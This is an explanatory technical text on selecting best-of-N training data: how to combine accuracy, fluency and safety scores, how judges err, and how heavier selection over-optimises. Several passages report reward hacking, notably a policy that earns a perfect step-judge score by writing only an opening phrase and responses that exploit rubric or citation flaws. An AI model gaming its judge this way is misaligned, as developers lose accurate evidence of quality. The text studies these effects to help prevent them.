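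Multiplying scores is a compromise between a sum and a gate. Yuan and colleagues multiply helpfulness by safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a completely unsafe response gets zero however helpful it is, while a borderline one loses only part of its score. In the pool above, F has the highest product of accuracy and safety (72), ahead of C (56) and B (54). *CARE* (2026) computes a weighted score and multiplies it by zero if the response breaks any hard constraint.

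A majority vote across the three criteria can produce a cycle. A beats F on accuracy and fluency, F beats C on accuracy and safety, and C beats A on fluency and safety, so each loses to one of the others. If these three were the whole pool, a judge that compared two and then matched the winner against the third would always choose the third. The order of comparison would therefore decide which response the model learns from.

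A developer can also show the judge all the criteria and ask for a single score. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked somewhat better overall than their weighted sums, though a single score makes it harder to see why a response won.

The weakness of weighted sums also appears in real scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how edits to a model's answers to 300 medical questions changed a weighted checklist score. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Selecting by this score would therefore tend to favor a response that names an extra item but lacks the key recommendation over an otherwise similar response that has the recommendation but not the extra item.

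Reinforcement learning on that score made the problem much worse. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Changing the weights did not help (25.3). Grouping the same items, so that a group counted only if the response met all of them, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9, and using a single overall judgement raised it to 36.7. Both are still far below the original 54.1.

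### What each extra criterion costs

Selecting on several criteria at once gives each a smaller gain than selecting on it alone. Suppose scores on three criteria are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, and the response with the highest sum is selected. The sum has a standard deviation $\sqrt{3}$ times that of one criterion, so the expected gain in the sum is $\sqrt{3}$ times the gain from selecting on one criterion. Each criterion gets a third of this, which is $\sqrt{3}/3 = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, of what it would gain alone. The best of 16 responses gains 1.77 standard deviations on a single criterion but only 1.02 on each of three, about the same as the best of 4 gains on one criterion (1.03).

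With $k$ such criteria, each gets $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the full gain, or 18% for a rubric with 30 items. Real criteria are rarely independent. If each pair of three criteria has a correlation of 0.5, each criterion gets 82% of the full gain, because a candidate that is good on one tends to be good on the others. If the correlation is −0.3, each gets 37%.

A weighted sum also favours whichever criterion has the widest spread of scores. If the standard deviation is 3 for accuracy and 1 for fluency and safety, an unweighted sum gives accuracy 90% of its full gain and the other two 30% each. What matters is the weight multiplied by the spread:

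$$\text{share of the full gain for criterion } i = \frac{w_i \sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of criterion $i$ within the pool. A base model that always writes well may get a 9 or 10 for fluency every time, and then fluency hardly affects the choice, whatever its official weight. Dividing each score by its standard deviation evens out the influence. But doing this separately for each prompt can turn a trivial difference in punctuation into a deciding factor, so a standard deviation calculated across many prompts is usually safer.

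A gate has a different cost, which is that some prompts lose all their candidates. As with rare answers, the chance that a pool contains nothing usable is $(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is now each candidate's chance of passing the gate:

| Pass rate | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 41% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Adding gates leaves more pools empty. Three independent gates that each pass 50% of candidates will together pass one in eight, and 12% of pools of 16 will have no candidate left. The prompts lost this way are mostly those on which the base model is least safe or least accurate, so the training set has the fewest examples where the model most needs improvement. The developer can sample more candidates for those prompts or write responses by hand.

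If safety only has to be good enough and half the candidates pass, a safety gate is a better choice than an equal sum of accuracy and safety. With 16 candidates and independent criteria, a gate at the median leaves about eight. The most accurate of them is about 1.4 standard deviations above average on accuracy and 0.8 on safety, while the candidate with the highest sum is about 1.25 above average on each.

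### LaMDA's threshold and weighted sum

Google's LaMDA (2022) combined a safety gate with a weighted sum of quality scores. Thoppilan and colleagues split quality into three yes/no questions. A reply is sensible if it makes sense in context and does not contradict anything said earlier. It is specific if it fits this conversation in particular. If someone says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is not specific, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is. A reply is interesting if it would make people curious or take notice, for example by being surprising, funny or perceptive.

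Scoring replies on sensibleness alone would have rewarded dull ones. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a simple program with only two replies, "I don't know" for questions and "Ok" for statements, which still gets 70% on this measure.

Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model. Five other crowdworkers rated each of its replies on each criterion, and a yes required at least three votes. A reply that a rater marked as not sensible was automatically marked as not specific and not interesting too, so sensibleness came before the other two criteria. An ordinary weighted sum has no such order and treats a rubric "as an unordered checklist" (*Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, 2026).

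For safety, crowdworkers held another 8,000 conversations, and in some of them they tried to provoke bad replies. A reply counted as safe only if at least two of three raters found no violation of each safety objective.

Thoppilan and colleagues then fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these ratings, so the same model wrote the candidates and judged them. When answering a user, the software dropped any candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

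$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

and showed the user the winner. The team chose the triple weight because it worked well on all the measures. Suppose "I don't know" is certain to be sensible and has no chance of being specific or interesting. It scores 3.0. A reply with an 80% chance of being sensible, 70% of being specific and 20% of being interesting scores 3.3 and wins, whereas on sensibleness alone it would lose.

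The team also used the predicted scores to build training data. They took 2.5 million dialogue turns from the pre-training data, kept the 800,000 (32%) that scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned LaMDA to produce each of those turns from the conversation before it. This step filtered existing text by score, rather than choosing among candidate responses sampled from LaMDA. The best-of-N step came later, when the model answered users.

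The largest model, with 137 billion parameters, improved on all six measures:

| Measure | Pre-trained model | After fine-tuning for quality and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% |
| Grounded | 57.9% | 67.9% |
| Informative | 41.3% | 50.5% |

The pre-trained model had also picked its replies from 16 candidates, but by their likelihood and length. The gains therefore come from some mixture of better training data and better selection among candidates, which the published results do not separate. Groundedness rose by ten points even though it was not yet one of the criteria. Further training with a search tool raised it to 73.2%.

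Thoppilan and colleagues merged many safety objectives into one score, which they considered a key limitation. For example, a developer could not give medical harm more weight than rudeness.

### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta trained two reward models for *Llama 2* (2023), one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model struggled to judge both. Each model scores responses from 0 to 1, and Meta used one of the two scores for each response instead of adding them. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as one that might lead to unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

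On a tagged prompt, a refusal with a safety score of 0.99 therefore beats a useful answer with 0.95. On other prompts, the combined score jumps at the threshold. A very helpful response might get a combined score of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, and 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16.

From the pool of six, this rule picks A on an ordinary prompt and E on a tagged one, the two candidates that none of the earlier rules chose. This uses accuracy in place of helpfulness and a threshold of 4.

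In Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. Many unsafe responses to untagged prompts could therefore still be judged on helpfulness, and the rule depended heavily on tagging the right prompts.

*Llama 2* gives this rule for PPO, the reinforcement learning stage, not for best-of-N selection. For the best-of-N stage, it says only that Meta scored the samples with the best reward model available at the time. Meta used only best-of-N fine-tuning up to the fourth version of the chat model and added PPO afterwards. Before using the combined score in PPO, Meta rescaled it to keep training stable and to balance it against the KL penalty. The score and the penalty can have mismatched spreads, the same problem that affects a weighted sum.

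### Rubric-based selection in 2026

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a best-of-N dataset with many criteria per prompt. Their rubrics cover about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following, and average more than 30 yes/no items per prompt in medicine and writing. For the fine-tuning data, they sampled six candidates per prompt from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and kept the highest-scoring one if it scored above 0.6. Each candidate's score was the total weight of the items it met, divided by the highest possible total.

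Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the resulting 30,000 examples raised its score on HealthBench, a medical test, from 22.8 to 44.4, and its score on an instruction-following test from 49.5 to 80.0. A smaller model also improved on most tests but lost 1.5 points on graduate-level science questions.

Increasing the pool from 1 candidate to 12 raised the average rubric score of the selected responses from 63.5 to 79.5. The trained model's HealthBench score rose less, from 43.6 to 48.8.

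The 0.6 cutoff applies to the composite score, so it does not guarantee a minimum on safety or any other criterion. A response could fail every safety item and still pass if the other items carried enough weight.

Even so, this additive score did much less harm in selection than in reinforcement learning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a four-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on RubricHub's published responses. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model and 26.0 after reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. A likely reason is that selection can only choose among answers GPT-5.1 already writes, while reinforcement learning can move a model towards answers that exploit the score. But GPT-5.1 is also much stronger than the model being trained, so training on its answers without any selection might have helped too.

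The wording of the items also matters. In a reinforcement learning test, Li and colleagues got better results from items that describe good features than from a mixture that also penalised bad ones (66.2 against 63.2 on HealthBench). They attribute the difference to the judge's low accuracy on negative items. Many safety criteria are naturally negative, but a positive wording such as "tells the user to call an ambulance" may be easier to judge than "does not delay urgent care".

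Rewording a penalty as points for avoiding a fault creates another problem. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for each undesirable property a response lacks, so an empty reply would get all of that credit.

*Interlock* (2026) uses a stricter rule for agents that carry out long computer tasks. Its judge inspects the finished files and can write and run its own tests. A run becomes training data only if it passes every required criterion and meets any separate quality threshold, so good formatting cannot make up for a missing file.

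*3DCodeFactory* (2026) directly tests filtering by rubric for agents that write code to build 3D scenes. It compares training on filtered runs with training on runs picked at random, which is essentially the control Lambert recommends. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 53.0 on one benchmark before this training, 63.9 after training on unfiltered runs, and 70.1 after training on filtered runs. Most of the improvement therefore came without filtering, which added about six points. In a blind human check, 87% of the runs the filter rejected were defective, and the filter caught 91% of the defective runs.

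## The judge that scores the candidates

A written criterion affects the training data only through the judge's scores, so two differently worded criteria that select the same responses produce the same dataset. A developer may ask for accuracy, but if the judge gives high scores to any confident response with a citation, the selected responses will be confident and contain citations, some of which may be false.

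### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | Accuracy | Fluency | Safety | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Good within their expertise, if they have time to check | Good | Good, with disagreement on borderline cases | Highest, often minutes per response | Missed factual errors, fatigue, personal taste |
| Reward model | Indirect, a guess at what its training labels would say | Good | Good on cases like those in its training data | Low, one number and no written text | Learned shortcuts such as length or format |
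| Prompted language model | Good on what it knows or can work out | Good | Can apply a written policy | Medium, a written verdict each time | Sensitivity to order, style and tone |
| Automatic checker | Exact for whatever it tests | Little beyond spelling and format | A few specific items | Low once someone has written the tests | Gaps in the tests, rejected correct answers |

Researchers usually check the other judges against people, but people often disagree with each other. In *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) put the usual upper limit on agreement between people at 70% to 80%.

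Reward models and prompted language models have different strengths. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can pick the one good response out of four. The reward model with the highest average score, which has only eight billion parameters, was right on 97% of safety items, 85% of factuality items and 78% of mathematics items. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, did worse on safety (88%) and factuality (76%) but better on mathematics (90%).

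A reward model's training labels determine what it can verify. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) tests decisions that have to follow written rules. On this benchmark, a reward model trained on the justifications for each decision was compared with one trained only on final answers. The responses it picked from pools of 16 scored 4.4 points higher on completeness and 1.7 points higher on accuracy.

A prompted judge usually has to work through a problem before it can grade a solution. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 3,740 solutions to hard mathematics problems, without reference answers. Half of the solutions were wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Judges that answered immediately were right 55% to 69% of the time, and those that reasoned first were right 74% to 79% of the time. Newer models would almost certainly do better, but any judge will have the same difficulty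 with problems near the limit of what it can solve.

Automatic checkers make the fewest mistakes on what they cover. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, so a program can pass and still be slow, insecure or wrong on other inputs. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what the user asked. A program that matches final answers against a reference can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected format. Malik and colleagues considered such matching so brittle that they checked all their mathematics items by hand.

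### Scoring candidates singly, in pairs or together

*Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge* (Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical setup for scoring a single response. The judge receives the conversation, the response and one criterion, and writes its reasons before giving a score from 1 to 5. In a paired comparison, the judge receives two responses and picks the better one. A judge can also receive the whole pool at once and rank or score every candidate.

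| Format | Calls for N = 4 | Calls for N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate singly | 4 | 16 |
| Every pair | 6 | 120 |
| Knockout tournament | 3 | 15 |
| Whole pool | 1 | 1 |

Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls for the two paired formats. A knockout takes few calls, but the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that its result may depend on the bracket. Enforcing a minimum standard requires scores, because the winner of a comparison may only be the better of two bad responses.

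When a judge scores each response on its own, the scores are often too coarse to distinguish similar candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored responses to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When GPT-5 compared two responses directly, it declared a tie in only 4% of pairs. Where the individual scores had tied but one response was better, it usually chose one, and 79% of those choices were right.

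With two candidates, comparing them captured 61% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and scoring each one separately captured 21%. About 7% of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which inflates both figures. In a stricter test, which used four candidates and took the number of tokens into account, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

Ranking the whole pool in one call can be much cheaper than comparing candidates in pairs. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) ranked 15 items both ways. The single call cost $0.02 and took 98 seconds, while the 105 paired comparisons cost $0.47 and took 42 minutes. The two rankings were about equally close to the reference ranking (correlations of 0.86 and 0.85). *RewardAnything* (2025) trains a judge to score a whole pool in one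 call.

Seeing the alternatives can also make a judge worse. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026), the best model that scored options separately picked the right candidate 62.6% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the best one that saw them as a set. Part of the gap seems to come from sensitivity to each option's position. Seeing the set was slightly better for choosing software tools.

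### What a judge's errors cost

Suppose scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution among the base model's responses to a prompt, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A response with a score of $s$ then has an average true quality of $\rho s$. Best-of-N picks the winner by score alone, so

$$\text{true gain} = \rho \times \text{apparent gain}$$

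With 16 candidates, the winner's score is 1.77 standard deviations above average. If $\rho$ is 0.6, its true quality is only 1.06 standard deviations above average, about what a perfect judge would get from four candidates (1.03). Raising $\rho$ to 0.8 would add 0.35 standard deviations of true quality, about as much as going from 16 candidates to 64 with the original judge (0.34).

The correlation $\rho$ also determines how often the judge picks the better of two randomly chosen responses, which is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. A $\rho$ of 0.6 gives about 70%, and 0.8 gives about 80%. A judge that picks correctly in 70% of pairs therefore still loses about 40% of the possible gain.

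Best-of-N chooses between responses to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores is the one within prompts. For Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, the correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the overall agreement came from differences in answer quality between prompts, which don't help to choose between answers to one prompt.

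According to the formula, the share of the possible gain that a judge captures should equal its within-prompt correlation. Landesberg's results for five judges on 500 prompts come close:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
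| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

These pools had only four candidates. The formula assumes that scores follow quality as closely at the very top as elsewhere, and it depends more on that assumption when pools are larger.

### Random error and shared bias

A model can learn very different things from two judges with the same $\rho$. Suppose the score is $0.6Q + 0.8X$, where $Q$ is true quality and $X$ is something unrelated to it, both measured in standard deviations. With 16 candidates, the winners gain 1.06 standard deviations of quality whatever $X$ is.

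If $X$ is random noise, there is no other effect. The judge wastes some of the candidates, but its mistakes are not systematic, so the model learns nothing from them. If $X$ is length, the winners are also 1.42 standard deviations longer than average. When the base model's responses average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the winners average 271. Fine-tuning on thousands of them increases the length of the model's answers more than it improves their quality.

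Averaging more scores reduces only the random part of the judge's error. Averaging four scores with independent errors would raise $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.83, but it would not remove a bias toward length that all four share. A panel of different models may not help much, because their mistakes overlap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) varied the emotional tone of responses and recorded when language-model judges changed their verdicts. The prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes, so some rewrites swayed almost every judge and others almost none.

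### Order and length

Early language-model judges often favoured the response they saw first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, usually chose the first response on 21 of 29 questions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no such bias in any of the five 2026 models it tested.

Older and smaller judges, which are tempting because they are cheap, still show position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost equally often, while the small Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time. The favored position varies too. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts when the order changed. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times. In *Disentangling and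 Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when the judge had to pick one of two summaries, swapping them reversed 24% of the verdicts from GPT-OSS-120b and 53% from DeepSeek-V3.1.

The order of the candidates can change a judge's choice even when the judge is able to find the deciding flaw. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between a machine-learning study design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chose the original in one order and the flawed copy in the other. In 92% of those cases, it identified the flaw when explaining its correct choice.

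If the software shuffles the candidates, a judge's preference for one position adds only random error. The preference becomes a shared bias if position is correlated with another difference between the candidates, as when a revised draft always comes after the original.

Length bias is a more serious problem because shuffling the candidates doesn't remove it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language models it tested. Longer answers may be better, so a correlation between length and verdict is weaker evidence of bias than a test with padded responses.

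### Text from the judge's own relatives

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own text. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against one another. The leakage score measures how much better a copy does when the judge is its teacher, the model whose answers it was trained on. A score of 23.6%, for example, could mean that each copy wins 62% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 38% when the other copy's teacher does.

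With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the average score was 23.6% for a Mistral model and 27.9% for a Qwen model. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero for both, so the effect is common but not universal. For Mistral with GPT-4o and Gemini, it also depended on how closely the judge was related to the source of the data:

| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
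| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small text classifier could tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82% of the time. The answers therefore contained detectable traces of the teacher. In a later test with GPT and Gemini judges, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

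When all the candidates come from one base model, this bias cannot favour one model over another, though it may still favour candidates that resemble the judge's style. It has more effect on pools that mix several models, and on the final evaluation. If the model that wrote the training data also grades the trained model, the measured improvement will probably be too large.

One of Li and colleagues' comparisons is closer to curation. The large models wrote none of the training answers and only chose the better of two existing ones to form preference pairs. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the training method, but it could also have happened because the models were judging answers instead of writing them.

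A judge's sensitivity to response order can be mistaken for bias toward its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family disagreed with a balanced panel on 58% of comparisons, but an estimated 88% of its choices simply followed whichever response came first.

### When fluency counts as accuracy

Process reward models are judges that score each step of a solution. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, built a test set called PRM-BiasBench to find out what these judges respond to. They took worked solutions to mathematics problems and made eight kinds of edit, four that kept the meaning and four that damaged the solution or its match with the question. Scores run from 0 to 1. These are the average changes for two judges with seven billion parameters:

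| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen judge | Skywork judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair the solution with another question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Harmless rewording didn't affect either judge's scores, as a developer would want. But Skywork's score barely fell when a solution contained an invented assumption, and many solutions to the wrong question kept high scores. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which judge handles swapped questions better, so the ranking of the two is uncertain.

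Tiwari and colleagues describe such judges as fluency detectors. The edits don't establish this, because the damaged solutions were as fluent as the originals, but their reinforcement learning experiment is better evidence. They trained a small model to maximise the score from a smaller Skywork judge. The model's average score on new problems reached 0.64, up from 0.25 before training, but its accuracy on the training problems never rose above 4%. Rephrasing its solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the score to 0.47, so 43% of the gain came from style. With the Qwen judge, the model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no errors and earned a perfect score.

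Step judges were also too lenient in other tests. In *PRMBench* (2025), two of them accepted over 95% of correct steps but caught only 17% of wrong ones on average. If half the steps were correct, only about 53% of the steps such a judge accepted would be correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) suggests a cause in the training data. In one widely used dataset, 73% of the steps are correct, although only 14% of the full solutions are. However, a Skywork judge in *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) was too strict, catching 93% of wrong steps but accepting only 23% of correct ones.

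A judge that confuses fluency with accuracy can turn two criteria into one. The fluent falsehood about antibiotics scores 0 for accuracy and 10 for fluency, and the clumsy truth scores 10 and 3, so the truth wins by 13 to 10 under an equal sum. If the judge's accuracy score is instead the average of accuracy and fluency, the falsehood gets 5 for accuracy and the truth gets 6.5, so the falsehood wins by 15 to 9.5. The official weights are still equal, but fluency now has three times the influence of accuracy. The falsehood would also pass a filter that requires a minimum accuracy score of 5.

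### Testing a judge on pools

Tests of reward models traditionally involve picking the better of two responses, but curation requires picking the best of many. The RMB benchmark includes both tasks. In its best-of-N part, a judge passes an item only if it ranks the winner above every loser. GPT-4o, the best judge overall at the time, was right on 82% of the helpfulness pairs but only 64% of the best-of-N items.

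Zhou and colleagues then used reward models to choose among five responses and measured the quality of their choices on other benchmarks. RMB's best-of-N scores generally predicted these results better than its pair scores did. RewardBench, an older test based on pairs, predicted them poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had even found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 supplied RMB's labels, and people agreed with them on only 75% to 78% of a sample, so some choices recorded as mistakes may be correct.

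RewardBench 2 pairs most prompts with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on it, then used each to choose among 16 responses per prompt from one language model on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the two sets of average scores was 0.87.

The correlation across 113 models is strong evidence that RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results, but because those models vary widely in quality, it is less useful for choosing between the top few. The experiment did not train a model on the selected responses. None of the benchmark's six areas measures fluency.

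The test was much worse at predicting reinforcement learning results. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar language models, and some high-scoring ones did badly because they had been built from a different starting model than the language model being trained.

A test of the judge should use candidates that are as hard to tell apart as those in the real pools. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses, the same judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21% to 67%. In a pilot with 24 prompts, all the candidates came from one model, as they usually do in curation. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2% of the possible gain.

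### Reducing the errors

A judge that has a reference answer can compare a response against it instead of solving the problem itself. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. The Libra team relied partly on reasoning models with reference answers to label its solutions, while reasoning models without them were wrong on at least a fifth of the same kind of material. The team didn't test the same judge with and without references. References also cost money to produce, and many open-ended prompts have no single correct answer.

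Using a separate judge for each criterion lets a developer pick the best one for each. In RMB's best-of-N part, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of helpfulness (71%) but got only 52% on harmlessness, where GPT-4o got 68%. Still, across all 19 judges in RMB's results, the two best-of-N scores have a positive correlation of about 0.78, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the conflict when they conclude that one judge can hardly excel at both. They report a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the top ten judges, but picking the judges with the best combined scores tends to create such a trade-off. Even with separate judges, fluency can affect the accuracy score. To check for that, a developer can edit one property at a time, as PRM-BiasBench does, and see which scores change.

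For paired comparisons, the developer can show the judge both orders and count the pair as a tie if the winner changes. This removes the effect of a consistent preference for one position, but it can discard a lot of data. In *Who Judges Matters*, 55% of pairs got different winners in the two orders. Judging each pair once in a random order takes less compute and leaves only random error.

A judge from an unrelated family is the simplest protection against preference leakage. Li and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-4's bias towards its students. Taking human verdicts as correct, they measured the gap between its rate of mistakes in the students' favour and its rate of mistakes against them. The gap was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 with a modified prompt. Having the judge reason first brought it to 15.6, and adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples brought it to 7.3.

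People can catch shared biases that these steps were not designed to catch, provided they look at the winners and not only at random candidates. Wahi describes a system whose pass rate with a judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after a prompt change that copied vocabulary the judge favoured. Only a measure independent of the judge could reveal that the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

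Comparing the winners with their full pools on length, formatting and tone is a simple first check, since the model will learn any large difference. Reviewers can then read some cases closely. Landesberg found that a narrow gap between scores was a poor guide to which cases needed a second opinion, and that disagreement between repeated judgements was a better one. A random sample also did well, and it lets reviewers estimate the error rate. If they find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen winners, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

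## When more selection makes the responses worse

Over-optimisation occurs when harder selection raises the winners' scores but lowers their true quality. In best-of-N, selecting harder means drawing more candidates. Let $S_N$ be the average score of winners from pools of N, and $V_N$ their average true quality. $S_N$ never falls as N grows, because an extra candidate cannot lower the highest score in a pool, so over-optimisation begins at the N where $V_N$ starts to fall.

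A judge can give badly wrong scores without causing over-optimisation. If it scores every response five points too high, the same responses still win because, as Wahi notes, adding a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. Random error need not cause over-optimisation either. Normally distributed errors with the same spread for every response shrink the gain in quality, but the winners still get better with every candidate added.

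Now suppose that 2% of the base model's responses exploit a flaw in the judge, for example by citing a source that doesn't exist. These exploits get the top score and are worth 0. The quality of the other 98% is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the judge scores them correctly. A pool of N contains no exploit with probability $0.98^N$, and the winner of such a pool has an average quality of N/(N + 1). Any other pool produces a worthless winner, so

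$$V_N = 0.98^N \times \frac{N}{N+1}$$

| N | Exploits among the winners | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 13% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 73% | over 0.99 | 0.27 |

Quality peaks at N = 7, and from N = 34 onward the selected responses are worse than responses picked at random, even though this judge ranks 96% of random pairs correctly, an excellent benchmark result. The best N is larger when the flaw is rarer. It is roughly one divided by the square root of the flaw's frequency, so a flaw in one response per thousand moves the peak to N = 31, where the average quality is 0.94.

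### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy then picked the response it scored highest out of N from a language model, and the gold model scored that response.

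The proxy's score kept rising with N, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well.

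The curve is a parabola in $d$ that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak were at N = 7, the whole gain would be gone at about N = 210. In the 2% example, the gain is gone at N = 34, so the measured decline was much gentler than one sharp flaw would produce.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so gold scores fell less under heavy selection. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger base model gained less from selection because it started from a higher gold score, but its score peaked and began to decline at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

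In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same rise and fall. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. KL divergence is thus a poor way to compare the risk of over-optimisation between methods.

The gold judge belonged to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so they may have shared mistakes that the experiment couldn't detect. People's labels can also differ from what people want, and a second reward model can't measure that difference.

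Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, after repeating the experiment on a larger scale. They used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to choose from up to 8,192 candidates per prompt.

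The gain at the best N grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish steeply. The pattern held, with a looser fit, when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

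Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how strongly to select. The KL divergence worth using grows with the logarithm of $M$, the number of comparisons. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N grows with $\log N$, the pool size $N$ can grow as some power of $M$.

### Why the top of the ranking decides

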